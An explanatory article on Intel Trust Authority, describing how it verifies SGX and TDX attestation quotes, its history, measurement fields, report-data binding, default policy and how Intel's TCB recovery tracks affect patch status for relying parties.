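# Intel Trust Authority as an attestation verifier independent of the cloud provider

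## What is Intel Trust Authority, and what problem was it built to solve?

Intel Trust Authority is an online service from Intel that checks whether a computer is running in a hardware-protected mode and which software it loaded. A customer's program sends the service signed evidence from the hardware. The service examines the evidence and returns a signed statement of its findings, which another system can use to decide whether to trust the computer with a secret. Intel opened the service to the public in September 2023. Intel aims it mostly at organisations that rent machines from a cloud company and want to verify them without relying on that company's assurances.

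### Keeping the machine's operator out

Encryption protects a file on a disk or on its way across a network, but not while a program is using it, because the processor ordinarily works on decrypted data in memory. On a rented server, that memory belongs to the cloud company, which runs a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor can read whatever those virtual machines hold in memory. So can an administrator with enough access, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor.

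A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor or GPU that keeps all of these parties out. By Intel's definition, a TEE protects the confidentiality and integrity of its contents, so outside software cannot read the data or replace or modify the code. The industry calls this way of computing "confidential computing."

Intel has two designs. The older, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a region, called an enclave, inside a single application. A developer moves the sensitive part of a program, such as the code that handles cryptographic keys, into the enclave, where even the server's operating system cannot read it. The newer, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system and all its applications. Intel calls this machine a trust domain (TD). Intel supports TDX on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable server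 processors and on Xeon 6.

SGX requires customers to trust less code than a trust domain does, but it is less convenient. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), explains that developers must adapt an application for SGX. That effort is reasonable for a small critical component but becomes a burden across thousands of virtual servers. A trust domain runs existing software without deep changes, but its protected boundary includes a complete operating system, and a flaw anywhere in that system can expose the data.

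A customer also needs a way to check that the protection is switched on. Over a network, a trust domain and an ordinary virtual machine can look alike, and a cloud company could start the wrong one by mistake or on purpose. Remote attestation gives the customer evidence of which one is running. The hardware computes measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of the code and configuration loaded into the protected environment. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes in any way. The platform then produces a quote, a signed piece of evidence that contains the measurements and 64 bytes of data that the workload chooses. The signature traces back to a certificate from Intel, so someone without a genuine Intel processor should not be able to produce a valid quote.

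Intel takes its names for the parties to this exchange from RFC 9334, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force that gives remote attestation a common vocabulary. Four of its roles matter here:

- The attester is the environment that has to prove what it is, and that supplies the evidence. An SGX enclave or a trust domain can be an attester.
- The verifier evaluates the evidence and states a result.
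- The relying party acts on the result. It is whichever system would suffer if it trusted the attester wrongly, for example a service that guards decryption keys.
- The endorser vouches for something that the verifier could not establish from the evidence alone, such as whether a signing key really belongs to a genuine processor. For Intel processors the endorser is Intel.

### One key release, step by step

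Suppose a company has trained an AI model and wants to run it on rented servers. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are its most valuable property, and anyone who copies them has the model. With Intel Trust Authority as the verifier, the company could proceed like this:

1. It encrypts the weights and uploads the encrypted file to the cloud. The decryption key stays in a key service on the company's own premises.
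2. The cloud company starts a trust domain containing the software that will run the model. That software generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests a quote. It puts a hash of the public key into the 64 bytes that it is free to fill.
3. The software sends the quote to Intel Trust Authority. The service verifies the signatures, tests the evidence against any rules the company has written, and issues an attestation token. The token is a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed statements, and each statement in it is a claim.
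4. The software forwards the token to the key service, which checks Intel's signature and compares the measurements with those of the software that the company approved. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the trust domain's public key and sends it over. Only the software inside the trust domain holds the private key that opens it.

If the cloud company had altered the software in step 2, the measurements would have been different and the key would not have been released.

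The key service makes the decision in step 4, while Intel only reports its findings. Intel says explicitly that a relying party needs its own logic to parse and appraise the token. A key service that checked only Intel's signature would skip most of the check.

Intel has published a working version of this arrangement. Its release notes (Intel, 2025) list a tutorial, added in April 2024 with a script that runs through each step, in which a container with an encrypted AI model acts as the attester and Intel's own Key Broker Service acts as the relying party. Deshpande and Yeluri, who worked on security at Intel, proposed the same pattern for competing financial firms that want to detect fraud together without sharing their records, and for hospitals that train a shared diagnostic model while keeping patient data private.

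A quote identifies the software that the machine loaded. If that software has an exploitable flaw, its measurement still matches the approved one. Deshpande and Yeluri's claim is therefore too strong when they write that the service asserts that neither the TEE nor the workload inside it has been compromised.

### The case for a separate verifier

In the example Intel runs the verifier, but the cloud company can run one too. Microsoft's Azure Attestation service, for example, checks machines in Microsoft's cloud. This arrangement is convenient, but step 4 is its weak point. The cloud company cannot easily forge a quote, because it does not hold the processor's signing key. But it does control its own verifier, and the key service receives only the token. Whoever controls the verifier could make it sign a favourable token for a machine that had failed the check or had never produced a quote.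 The customer would then be depending again on the cloud company's good conduct, which the TEE was bought to avoid.

Intel (2022) made this argument when it announced the service, saying that a third party between customer and cloud "helps provide objectivity and independence". It also stressed that the service would run independently of whoever hosts the workload. Deshpande and Yeluri, borrowing a phrase from Microsoft, wrote that customers increasingly wanted "separation of duties" between the cloud provider and the authority that verifies the provider's infrastructure. The phrase comes from accounting and internal control, where the employee who makes a payment should not be the one who approves it.

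Microsoft's other recorded comment, a statement on Intel's product page, is more modest. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, welcomes the service because it gives Azure customers "a choice for their attestation verifiers". Customers get a verifier separate from their cloud provider only if they choose one.

Neither the 2022 announcement nor the post by Deshpande and Yeluri cites a case in which a cloud company's verifier gave a false answer. Their argument is about who would be in a position to cheat. That seems fair, because a customer would have little chance of noticing a false token, so the absence of known cases would prove less than it appears to.

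How much separation a customer gets from the cloud provider depends on where it keeps the key. Intel says customers can run a key management system on their own premises or use the cloud provider's vault, such as Azure Key Vault. With Azure Key Vault, Intel issues the attestation result but a Microsoft service acts on it, so access to the key again depends on the cloud provider. The model company in the example avoided this by keeping its key service on its own premises.

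The separate verifier does not have to be Intel, which is already the endorser in this scheme. A customer can verify quotes itself with Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), software that Intel publishes for producing and verifying them. Intel's main argument for using its service instead is convenience. *Intel® Trust Authority Attestation Service Now in General Availability*, the launch post by Intel vice president Rao, presents the service as a way to avoid the cost and complexity of building one's own. Intel adds in its documentation that a customer with machines in several clouds can write one set of rules and apply it everywhere, instead of reconciling results from a different verifier in each. This may be the more persuasive reason for a large organisation, and it does not depend on distrust of the cloud company.

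### From Project Amber to a free service

Intel announced the service at its Intel Vision event on 11 May 2022, under the code name Project Amber. It planned a customer pilot for the second half of that year and general availability for the first half of 2023. The first version would support Intel's own TEEs, and Intel planned to add other makers' TEEs and other devices later.

In 2023 Microsoft began a preview of TDX virtual machines on Azure and at the same time announced support for Project Amber as a verifier for them. The general release came slightly behind schedule. Intel dates the limited release to August 2023 and general availability to September, when it renamed Project Amber to Intel Trust Authority. Customers bought subscriptions through Intel's sales staff. Rao put the service's uptime at 99.95% or better, which allows a little over four hours of downtime a year, during which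 a machine that needs a fresh token to obtain its keys would have to wait.

Intel had already acted as a verifier through an older attestation service for SGX. That service used a signature scheme called Enhanced Privacy ID, and Intel later shut it down because many of the processors that used the scheme had passed the end of their servicing life. In its advance notice, Intel directed users of the old service to either DCAP or "Intel Trust Authority". After the shutdown, Intel gave the same advice but wrote "Intel Tiber Trust Authority", because it had since added the Tiber brand to the product's name. By 2026 Intel had gone back to the shorter name. Project Amber, Intel Tiber Trust Authority and Intel Trust Authority are all the same service.

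Intel has partly delivered the promised extension beyond its own TEEs. According to its release notes, support for verifying NVIDIA's H100 GPUs became generally available in September 2024. Support for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) followed in October and November. A TPM is a secure component, often a separate chip, that stores keys and can provide evidence of how a machine started up. Cloud companies also supply virtual TPMs in software. In April 2025 Intel added support for Confidential Space, a Google Cloud product then in private preview, and again said the purpose was to separate the verifier from the platform provider.

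Intel first offered to verify SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX, in a test version in June 2024. In May 2025, the feature was still a preview that customers had to request from their Intel representative, and Intel's 2026 documentation does not list SEV-SNP as an evidence type. So a customer whose cloud machines run on AMD processors cannot yet count on Intel Trust Authority as a production verifier, even though the original announcement described a service for many kinds of TEE.

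In June 2025 Intel made subscriptions free for customers who use TEEs on Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud or IBM Cloud. Intel sells the processors that the service checks, so it can recover the cost of the free service if more confidential workloads move to Intel hardware as a result. Nelly Porter, who manages Google's confidential computing products, says the free external verifier has "dramatically lowered adoption barriers" for the two companies' joint customers. Intel chose the quotation for its product page, and Porter gives no figures to support the claim.

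### The offer at the end of 2026

The service now accepts evidence from SGX enclaves, trust domains, physical and virtual TPMs, and NVIDIA GPUs. A customer can combine evidence from several of these in one request and get back one token, a process Intel calls composite attestation. The service remains free to use, and paid support is optional. The most recent entry in Intel's release notes, from November 2025, covers tools for tracing hardware through the supply chain. The last changes to attestation itself listed in the notes are from June 2025.

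Intel's statements do not quite agree on where the attester may run. Its documentation lists on-premises hardware among the supported platforms. The product page names Azure, Google Cloud and IBM Cloud as the supported clouds, and the June 2025 release note adds that Intel does not currently offer support to customers outside those three. This could mean that Intel gives such customers no technical help, or that they cannot use the service at all. An organisation with its own Intel servers would have to clarify this with Intel first.

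Intel operates one web address for the European Union and another for the United States and the rest of the world. It excludes customers residing in the People's Republic of China, although TDX is on sale there. Antipov lists two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Volcano Cloud, among the providers that offer it. Customers in China can therefore rent a trust domain but must find another verifier for it.

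The service also holds a certificate for ISO 27001:2022, an international standard for managing information security. An auditor examined Intel's controls and procedures before granting it, so the certificate is useful evidence that Intel runs the service with care. It does not show that any particular token is correct. Intel offers a separate audit procedure for that, called Faithful Verification.

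Intel is phasing out SGX, one of the evidence types. When TDX first appeared, Intel described it as an additional choice, not a replacement for SGX, as SecurityWeek reported at the time. In October 2026 Intel changed course. The forthcoming Xeon generation, Diamond Rapids, will be the last to support SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, and Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s. Antipov points out that organisations that use SGX to check specific software components will have to rethink their designs, because a trust domain includes much more code. Intel will also have to move the parts of Intel Trust Authority that generate tokens before that support ends, because they run inside SGX enclaves.

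## How does the service check an SGX or TDX quote?

The key-release example covered only briefly how a trust domain obtains its quote and how Intel Trust Authority decides that the quote is genuine. TDX and SGX use mostly the same mechanisms for both, so this section follows one TDX request from start to finish and then describes what changes for an SGX enclave.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Athens security company CENSUS, gives a detailed outside account of the process. CENSUS ran trust domains on Google Cloud machines that were then in private preview. It looked at two ways of verifying their quotes, through Intel's service and directly against Intel's published certificates. It sent the first version of its findings to Google and Intel for comment.

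### One TDX request in order

The client program, which runs inside the trust domain, first asks Intel Trust Authority for a nonce, a value used for only one request. The nonce lets the service distinguish a new quote from an old one that someone has stored and resent. The client receives the value, its time of issue and a signature. When the client sends this back, the signature lets the service confirm that it issued the nonce. In the sample in Intel's (2024) Python client reference, the value is 64 bytes long.

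To get evidence from the hardware, the client then joins the nonce to any data being attached, such as a public key, hashes the result, and passes the hash to the operating system. The Linux kernel (2023) has had a standard interface for this since version 6.7. A program writes up to 64 bytes to the interface and reads back the evidence.

Behind that interface, the processor first produces a local report containing the trust domain's measurements and the 64 bytes. Only software on the same machine can check this report, because the processor authenticates it with a key that stays on the chip. Intel Trust Authority runs on a different machine, so the report has to be converted into a form that a remote verifier can check.

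The quoting enclave, a small SGX program that Intel writes and signs, converts the report into a quote by signing it with an attestation key. The enclave derives this key from a secret fused into the processor. The cloud company runs the enclave outside the trust domain but cannot choose what it signs, because SGX keeps the host out of the enclave's memory. If the company refused to run the enclave, the customer would get no quote and would release no key.

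This arrangement means that TDX quotes depend on SGX. A future Xeon without SGX will need another way of signing them.

The quoting enclave is also one of the parts outsiders can inspect. CENSUS rebuilt it from Intel's public source code and got the same measurement as the copy Intel shipped with DCAP 1.19, so anyone can read the code to learn what that version does before it signs.

The client then submits the quote to Intel Trust Authority over an encrypted connection, with an API key that identifies the customer. The same request can include the signed nonce, the full text of the attached data and the identifiers of the customer's own policies. The client can also send an event log, which lists the components the machine measured as it started.

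The relying party can make this request instead, which Intel calls the background-check model. It collects the quote from the trust domain, submits it and receives the token directly. Intel requires only an API key and the service's web address for this. In what Intel calls the passport model, the trust domain fetches the token and presents it. A key service that uses the background-check model can request the nonce itself, so it knows when the exchange began.

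The service checks the quote's signatures and the certificates behind them. It recomputes the hash of the nonce and the attached data and compares it with the one in the quote. If these checks pass, it evaluates the customer's policies, copies the measurements into a token and signs it.

### What changes for an SGX enclave

An SGX request follows the same path, except that the processor reports on the enclave directly rather than through the TDX module, the Intel software that manages trust domains.

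The developer has more to do for an SGX enclave. Intel's client code runs in the ordinary application around the enclave and cannot create the enclave's report, so the developer must write a function inside the enclave that does. Intel requires this function to put a 32-byte SHA-256 hash into the report data. Trust domains use SHA-512, which produces 64 bytes. The SGX client also needs DCAP on the machine to obtain the quote, whereas the current TDX client uses the Linux interface.

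An SGX enclave's measurement is final once the enclave has started. But a TDX trust domain has to boot a whole operating system, so it has extra registers that keep accumulating measurements while it runs.

### From the quote back to Intel's root certificate

A valid signature on a quote shows that the signer held a particular attestation key. The service must also check that the key belongs to a genuine quoting enclave on a genuine Intel processor, so it follows a chain of signatures back to Intel's root certificate, which it already trusts.

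The attestation key is created on the machine, so Intel has not certified it directly. A second Intel enclave on the same machine, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, certifies it instead. The quoting enclave sends a report identifying itself and the new key to the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which signs the report with the platform's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK). Intel has issued a certificate for the PCK, and the rest of the chain consists of ordinary certificates.

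The table lists each link with the collateral a verifier needs from Intel's Provisioning Certification Service (PCS). A certificate authority (CA) issues certificates.

| Item | Key that signs it | Collateral from PCS |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | Attestation key, in the quoting enclave | None |
| Report on the quoting enclave and its attestation key | PCK, through the Provisioning Certification Enclave | PCK certificate; quoting enclave identity, Intel's signed description of the genuine enclave |
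| PCK certificate | Intel's Processor CA or Platform CA | That CA's certificate and its list of revoked PCK certificates |
| Certificate of the Processor CA or Platform CA | Intel's root CA | The root CA's revocation list |
| TCB Info, Intel's table of patch levels | Intel's TCB signing key, which the root CA certifies | The table and its signing certificate |

The verifier does not always have to download the PCK certificate. In the sequence that CENSUS describes, the machine's response already includes the full certificate chain. The revocation lists and TCB Info from Intel have to be newer than the certificate, since they contain what has changed since Intel issued it.

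The PCK certificate also contains a code called the FMSPC and security version numbers for the platform's firmware. The verifier uses the FMSPC to find the TCB Info for that type of processor, then compares the version numbers with the TCB Info to determine the platform's patch status. Intel issues a separate PCK certificate for each patch level, so a machine with new firmware also needs a new certificate before a verifier can recognize the update.

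To request a certificate, the platform sends PCS an identifier unique to its hardware, encrypted with an Intel public key so that an eavesdropper cannot use it to link requests from the same machine.

A token from Intel Trust Authority records which collateral the service used. The sample token in Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) contains hashes of the quote, TCB Info, the quoting enclave identity, and the supporting certificates and revocation lists. A customer who has kept the quote and collateral could repeat the check later and use these hashes to confirm that the inputs were identical.

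A customer who verifies quotes without Intel Trust Authority follows the same chain. CENSUS describes how to read the quote with an open-source library from Google, fetch the collateral from PCS and verify the signatures. CENSUS also validated the flow of keys and certificates and found no departures from the expected design. This is good evidence that the chain works as described. However, every certificate in it still comes from Intel, which can also derive the PCK private keys.

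A complete chain shows that a genuine quoting enclave signed the quote on a platform that Intel certified. The relying party needs the measurements to learn which software the machine loaded.

### What the measurements cover

The definitions below follow Intel. MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER apply to SGX, and the next six fields apply to TDX.

| Field | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| MRENCLAVE | The enclave's code and initial data, the order and position of its memory pages, and their security properties | Data that the enclave loads after it starts |
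| MRSIGNER | The public key of the enclave's author | Which of the author's programs is running, and which version |
| MRSEAM | The TDX module | Everything inside the trust domain |
| MRTD | The process of building the trust domain and its initial contents, typically its virtual firmware | The operating system and applications, which load later |
| RTMR0 | The configuration of the virtual firmware | The kernel and applications |
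| RTMR1 | The operating system's loader and kernel | Programs and files outside the kernel image |
| RTMR2 | The "OS application", in Intel's wording | Anything that the startup software does not record there |
| RTMR3 | Nothing by default; Intel reserves it for special uses | Everything, unless software in the trust domain writes to it |
| Debug attribute (SGX and TDX) | Whether the environment is in debug mode | Which software is running |

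MRENCLAVE identifies one exact build, so even a harmless correction changes it and the customer has to approve the new value. MRSIGNER stays the same across updates, but a relying party that checks only MRSIGNER would accept every enclave the same author has ever signed, including old versions with known flaws. Intel therefore provides separate fields for the product number and the security version, and a relying party that uses MRSIGNER should check both.

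MRSEAM is the hash of Intel's TDX module, which runs alongside the hypervisor in a special processor mode called SEAM. All the trust domains on a machine depend on this module for their isolation. As of April 2025, CENSUS had found no official documentation or tool that would let an outsider rebuild the module and reproduce its hash, as CENSUS had done for the quoting enclave. A customer could therefore compare MRSEAM with a value received from someone else, but could not derive that value from source code.

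CENSUS also found that MRSIGNERSEAM, the field meant to identify the module's signer, contained no value. Intel told CENSUS to expect this when Intel is the signer. Intel's published sample TCB Info for TDX fits that explanation, because it also gives the module's signer as all zeros. A relying party therefore cannot use MRSIGNERSEAM to check a signing key the way it can use MRSIGNER.

The four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs) work differently from the other fields. Software cannot set an RTMR to a value of its choice. It can only extend the register, which means hashing the old contents together with a new measurement:

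`new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new measurement)`

The symbol ‖ joins two strings of bytes end to end. Each value depends on everything before it, so a malicious program that loads late during startup cannot erase the record of its own loading. The final value is a hash that does not reveal the individual steps, so a verifier needs the event log to see them. The verifier can repeat the calculation from the log and check whether the result matches the value in the quote.

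CENSUS tested how well a customer could predict these values. It took an Ubuntu 24.04 cloud image, packed the kernel, the initial file system and the startup settings into one file, and booted the image on Google Cloud. RTMR1 matched the prediction exactly. CENSUS could reproduce MRTD with a tool from Google, although part of the firmware's source code was not open to inspection. CENSUS did not try to predict RTMR0, which it considered harder because the value depends on events during startup.

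RTMR2 stayed at zero, which CENSUS says is normal for a machine that boots directly from a single packed file, so a customer could not have used it to identify the application. In the key-release example, the key service must verify that the approved program is running the model. If that program is stored on an ordinary disk outside the packed file, a cloud company could replace it without changing MRTD or RTMR1.

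To avoid this, the customer must make the measured part of the system check the rest. The Linux feature dm-verity, for example, checks each block of a disk against a hash. If the customer includes that hash in the startup settings, RTMR1 covers it, and the kernel rejects an altered disk. CENSUS recommends dm-verity or a similar mechanism for the NVIDIA driver, which has the same problem.

The debug attribute needs its own check because debug mode can remove the protection without changing the measurements. In debug mode, the host can read a trust domain's memory and processor state, and the operating system can read an enclave's memory. The attribute is not part of MRENCLAVE or MRTD, so a cloud company could start the customer's approved software in debug mode and obtain a quote with all the expected measurements. Intel warns against trusting an environment in debug mode with secrets.

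### How 64 bytes tie a nonce and a key to the quote

The measurements identify the software but not the particular exchange. An attacker could take a genuine quote, attach its own public key and ask the key service to encrypt the model's key with it. The 64 bytes that the workload fills, which Intel calls report data, prevent this. IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft standard for tokens of this kind, suggests filling them with a nonce, a public key or the hash of something too long to fit.

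Intel's client uses a hash, which has room for more. A 3072-bit RSA public key, the default size in Intel's client, takes up at least 384 bytes, and Intel accepts attached data of up to one megabyte. For an ordinary trust domain the formula is:

`report data = SHA-512(nonce ‖ user data)`

When Intel's open-source client collects TDX evidence, it computes a SHA-512 hash over the nonce and any attached data and stores it in the report data (Intel, 2024). The reference for Intel's Go client gives the same rule (Intel, 2025). Intel's page on tokens is inconsistent. It describes the report data of a trust domain as a cumulative SHA-512 hash, but a note on the same page requires a SHA-256 hash of the runtime data in the lower 32 bytes. An ordinary trust domain cannot store both, because the SHA-512 hash fills all 64 bytes of the report data.

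The note about SHA-256 does apply in two other cases. One is SGX, where the formula is:

`report data (32 bytes) = SHA-256(nonce ‖ user data)`

The other is a trust domain on Azure, which has its own scheme.

For an ordinary trust domain, the hash covers only the nonce and one piece of attached data. The word "cumulative" can be confusing because Intel lists four inputs: the nonce, runtime data, user data and attester-held data. Intel's Python client reference explains that the names for the attached data all refer to the same input. It is called runtime data in the request and user data in the client's code, and it can appear under another name in the token.

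Suppose an attacker intercepts the request from the key-release example and replaces the public key with its own. The service hashes the key it received, and the result differs from the hash in the quote. The attacker cannot change the hash in the quote without invalidating the attestation key's signature. It could generate a new quote for its own key from its own trust domain, but the measurements in that quote would be those of the attacker's software.

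The binding and the measurements thus depend on each other. Together they show that software with a certain measurement requested a quote containing a certain public key. They do not show that the software keeps the private key secret. To determine that, the customer has to know what the approved program does.

The nonce protects against replay only if the client includes one. The Linux kernel documentation recommends a nonce but allows any content, and Intel's Python client makes it optional. CENSUS prints a request that contains only a quote, and the service answered it with a token. Without a nonce, someone could submit a quote from last month and receive a token with today's date.

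In the key-release example, such a replay would not by itself reveal the weights, because the key service would encrypt the key to the weights, and only the original trust domain held the private key needed to decrypt it. A replay would do more harm where a relying party uses the token as proof of a machine's current state.

Intel uses its nonce to check that the quote is recent, but a relying party such as the key service may also want proof that the quote was made for its request. It can send the trust domain its own nonce, a random value to include in the attached data. Intel's 2026 sample token follows this pattern, with both a nonce and a public key in the runtime data. Similarly, in CENSUS's setup, the client sent a nonce, and the trust domain returned a quote containing the nonce and a hash of a newly made certificate. The client then accepted further connections only from a server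 with that certificate.

### Why Azure needs its own endpoint

On Azure, a Microsoft layer called a paravisor controls the report data, rather than the customer's software. The paravisor runs inside the trust domain, underneath the customer's operating system, and provides the machine with a virtual TPM, among other things. It uses the report data to tie its own information to the quote.

That information is a JSON object with a fixed structure, which Intel calls the Azure runtime data. A sample in Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) contains two public keys, one for signing and one for encryption, and settings such as whether secure boot and the TPM are on. The virtual TPM uses the signing key for its own evidence, so the key's presence in the quote lets a verifier connect that evidence to the trust domain.

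The object also has a 64-byte field for the customer's use. Intel's Azure client puts the usual hash there, and the paravisor's hash then covers it along with everything else:

`user-data field = SHA-512(nonce ‖ user data)`

`lower 32 bytes of report data = SHA-256(runtime data)`

A verifier has to check both hashes. It first confirms that the runtime data matches the report data, and then that the nonce and the customer's data match the field inside the runtime data. It needs two inputs, the paravisor's runtime data and the customer's data. The ordinary request accepts only one, which the service would hash with the nonce in a single step. Intel therefore added an endpoint, a web address for a particular kind of request, that accepts both. An Azure quote sent to the ordinary endpoint would fail the hash check even if the machine were genuine.

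The paravisor also affects what a customer can learn from the measurements. In the sample token with Azure's object, all four RTMRs are zero, so a customer can't use them to check the kernel. Intel says a customer can verify the kernel on Azure through the virtual TPM instead. But that evidence comes from Microsoft's software, so a customer who chose Intel as an independent verifier would still rely on a component from the cloud provider.

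### What the built-in default policy establishes

The service applies a default policy to every request, whether or not the customer has written any rules. Customers cannot view or change this policy. For SGX and TDX, Intel says the policy verifies the quoting enclave, checks that the chain of trust is unbroken, and requires the components that produced the quote to be up to date. If any check fails, the service returns an error and issues no token.

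Only the quoting components are required to be up to date. Intel treats the platform's patch status separately. For example, the service issued Intel's sample token from 2026 even though it reported the platform as out of date, with six Intel security advisories against it. That token lists "default" as its appraisal method, with no customer policy.

The default policy does not compare the measurements with approved values. Intel could not do this on its own because it does not know which software a customer has approved. Intel also does not mention debug mode among the default checks. The token has a value for an environment with debugging enabled, which suggests that such an environment can get a token.

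So a cloud company could start its own image in a genuine trust domain, put its own public key in the report data, and receive a token with a valid signature from Intel. The token would contain accurate measurements of the cloud company's software, but a key service that did not check them would release the key it holds. Intel tells customers never to rely on the default policy alone.

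## Who decides whether a platform's patches are current?

A platform that lacks security patches can still get a token, so the relying party has to decide what to do about the platform's TCB status. The cloud company chooses when to install Intel's fixes, Intel chooses which fixes a platform needs to count as current, and the relying party chooses how much delay to accept.

### From version numbers to a status

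A platform's PCK certificate contains sixteen security version numbers for components such as microcode, the low-level code that Intel can update inside a processor. It contains another for the Provisioning Certification Enclave. A TDX quote adds sixteen more for components including the TDX module. Intel can raise a component's number when it fixes a security flaw in that component.

TCB Info, Intel's signed table, sorts the patch levels for one type of processor from newest to oldest. Each level has a set of minimum version numbers, a date and a status. Intel tells verifiers to use the table as follows:

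1. Start with the newest level and compare its minimum numbers with the platform's.
2. If every number from the platform is equal or higher, give the platform that level's status and date.
3. If even one number is lower, move down to the next level and compare again.
4. If no level fits, treat the platform as unsupported.

For newer TDX modules, the verifier also looks up the module in a separate list and reads a status for it.

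Intel's sample table has two levels, whose requirements differ only in the number for the Provisioning Certification Enclave. The newer level requires at least 11, is dated November 2021 and counts as up to date. The older level requires at least 5, is dated January 2018 and counts as out of date. A platform with 10 therefore gets the older level, even if all its other components are current. The 2018 date makes the platform look almost four years behind, which may greatly overstate how outdated it is.

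Anyone with the same table and the same version numbers will get the same result. Intel, which writes and signs the table, decides which versions count as current.

### What each status means

The definitions below are Intel's. The advice in the last column follows from them, but Intel does not prescribe it.

| Status | Meaning | What a cautious relying party should do |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has the latest patches and no known advisory applies | Accept, if the measurements and debug attribute are also right |
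| SWHardeningNeeded | Patches are current, but a known flaw needs a change in the enclave's or trust domain's own software | Accept only builds known to contain the change |
| ConfigurationNeeded | Patches are current, but a known flaw also needs a change to a hardware setting | Read the advisory; accept only if the remaining risk is tolerable |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of these problems apply | Make both checks |
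| OutOfDate | The platform lacks patches that the table requires | Refuse, or accept for a limited time after reading the advisories |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | The platform lacks patches and needs a change to a setting | Refuse |
| Revoked | Intel has revoked the patch level and considers the platform untrustworthy | Refuse without exception |

A fully patched machine can still get the status ConfigurationNeeded, which Intel gives for several SGX advisories when hyper-threading is on. Hyper-threading lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once. For SWHardeningNeeded, Intel's collateral cannot show whether an enclave contains the necessary software change. The relying party can determine this from the enclave's measurement if it knows how the developer built the approved version.

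Intel leaves Revoked out of its list of statuses for Intel Trust Authority and does not explain how the service handles a revoked platform. A relying party can avoid this uncertainty by listing the statuses it accepts and rejecting all others.

A relying party may also overrule the status. For example, Intel says a relying party may choose, at its own risk, to accept a platform that is out of date only because it lacks fixes for very minor flaws. Google likewise writes in its security review of TDX 1.5 that customers can delegate verification to a service such as Intel's but "must ultimately own that decision".

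### How a TCB recovery changes the answer

When Intel fixes a flaw in the TCB, it usually starts a TCB recovery, which raises the patch level that platforms must reach. Intel publishes new PCK certificates and tables. A platform that was up to date can therefore become out of date without any change to the machine. If a recovery requires no changes on a platform, Intel certifies the existing level again under the new date.

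Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that host trust domains, gives a target of two recoveries a year. According to the guide, if the fix is in the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, the host must install it, reboot, register the platform with Intel again and fetch a new PCK certificate. A new TDX module can take less work, because some hypervisors can load one while trust domains keep running.

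A cloud company has to do this across its whole fleet. Intel therefore expects statuses other than UpToDate to be fairly common just after a recovery, and it gives verifiers a choice about when the new requirements take effect.

### The early and standard tracks

A verifier that requests TCB Info from PCS can ask for the "early" or the "standard" version, and gets the standard one if it does not specify. The early version usually appears on the day Intel discloses the flaws, and the standard version usually adds the same requirements 12 months later. Intel explains that without a grace period, a TCB recovery could suddenly shut out a large share of a relying party's users.

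Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* gives these dates for recent recoveries:

| Recovery | Early | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

In December 2026 the standard table therefore still follows recovery 20. One of the flaws that prompted recovery 21 is a race condition (an error in the timing of operations) in the TDX module, which Intel (2026) says may allow an attacker to gain privileges. A host that never installed the fix can still be UpToDate on the standard track ten months after Intel disclosed the flaw, although it has been OutOfDate on the early track since February.

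The number in the first column also appears in the tables, as the TCB evaluation data number. It increases with each recovery and is the same for all processor types, so a verifier can use it to tell which of two valid tables is newer. Since 2025, a verifier has also been able to request a table by any number between the standard version's and the early version's, inclusive. In March 2026, the standard table was number 18 and the early table number 21, so a customer whose host had reached recovery 20 could request table 20.

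Even the early track covers only flaws for which Intel has made a recovery. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed more flaws in the TDX module, one of them rated high. On fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, these flaws affect module version 1.5.28 and earlier, but recovery 21 requires only version 1.5.24, so a host could satisfy recovery 21 and still have them. The August advisory does not mention a recovery, and Intel's schedule as of June 2026 ends at 21. To find out whether a later recovery covers these flaws, a relying party can check PCS for a higher number.

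### Fortanix's objection and Intel's reply

Fortanix, which sells a competing attestation product, objected to the long gap between the tracks. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, explained that Intel's signature is valid on several versions of TCB Info at once, so a verifier that relied only on the signature could receive an old version and not know it. An infrastructure provider could then put off security updates for 12 months after disclosure without the workload's owner being able to tell.

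By Beekman's account, valid versions used to be at most six weeks apart. The gap grew to as much as six months with the March 2024 recovery and to 12 months with the November 2024 recovery. Fortanix raised the problem with Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of evaluation numbers. Beekman urged anyone who runs a verifier to use this list to check that its tables are recent enough.

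*Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a notice by Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel, confirms that Intel now keeps 12 months between the tracks, that standard is the default, and that PCS has a new endpoint for listing evaluation numbers. The notice does not mention Fortanix and presents the change mainly as help for partners whose machines are at a patch level between the two tracks. Beekman is the only source for the earlier gaps of six weeks and six months, and for the warning in September 2024.

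Intel's sample table from 2022 already contains an evaluation number. But verifiers had no signed statement of the newest number, so they could not tell whether 17, for example, was current or a year old.

The objection matters most when a verifier gets its collateral from the host. This is realistic because Intel requires production systems to keep a local copy of the collateral rather than request it from PCS for every check. If the cloud company runs that cache, it can supply the standard table. A customer can avoid the problem by running its own cache and requesting the early version, but it has to know about the setting, because the default gives the host an extra year.

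### Which track does Intel Trust Authority use?

Intel does not say in its documentation which track the service uses, but it writes that the service gets each new recovery "as soon as it is published" and immediately applies it to attestation results, while cloud companies need time to patch their machines. That fits only the early track, because on the standard track the cloud companies would already have had a year to patch, and Intel would have little reason to warn customers about delays.

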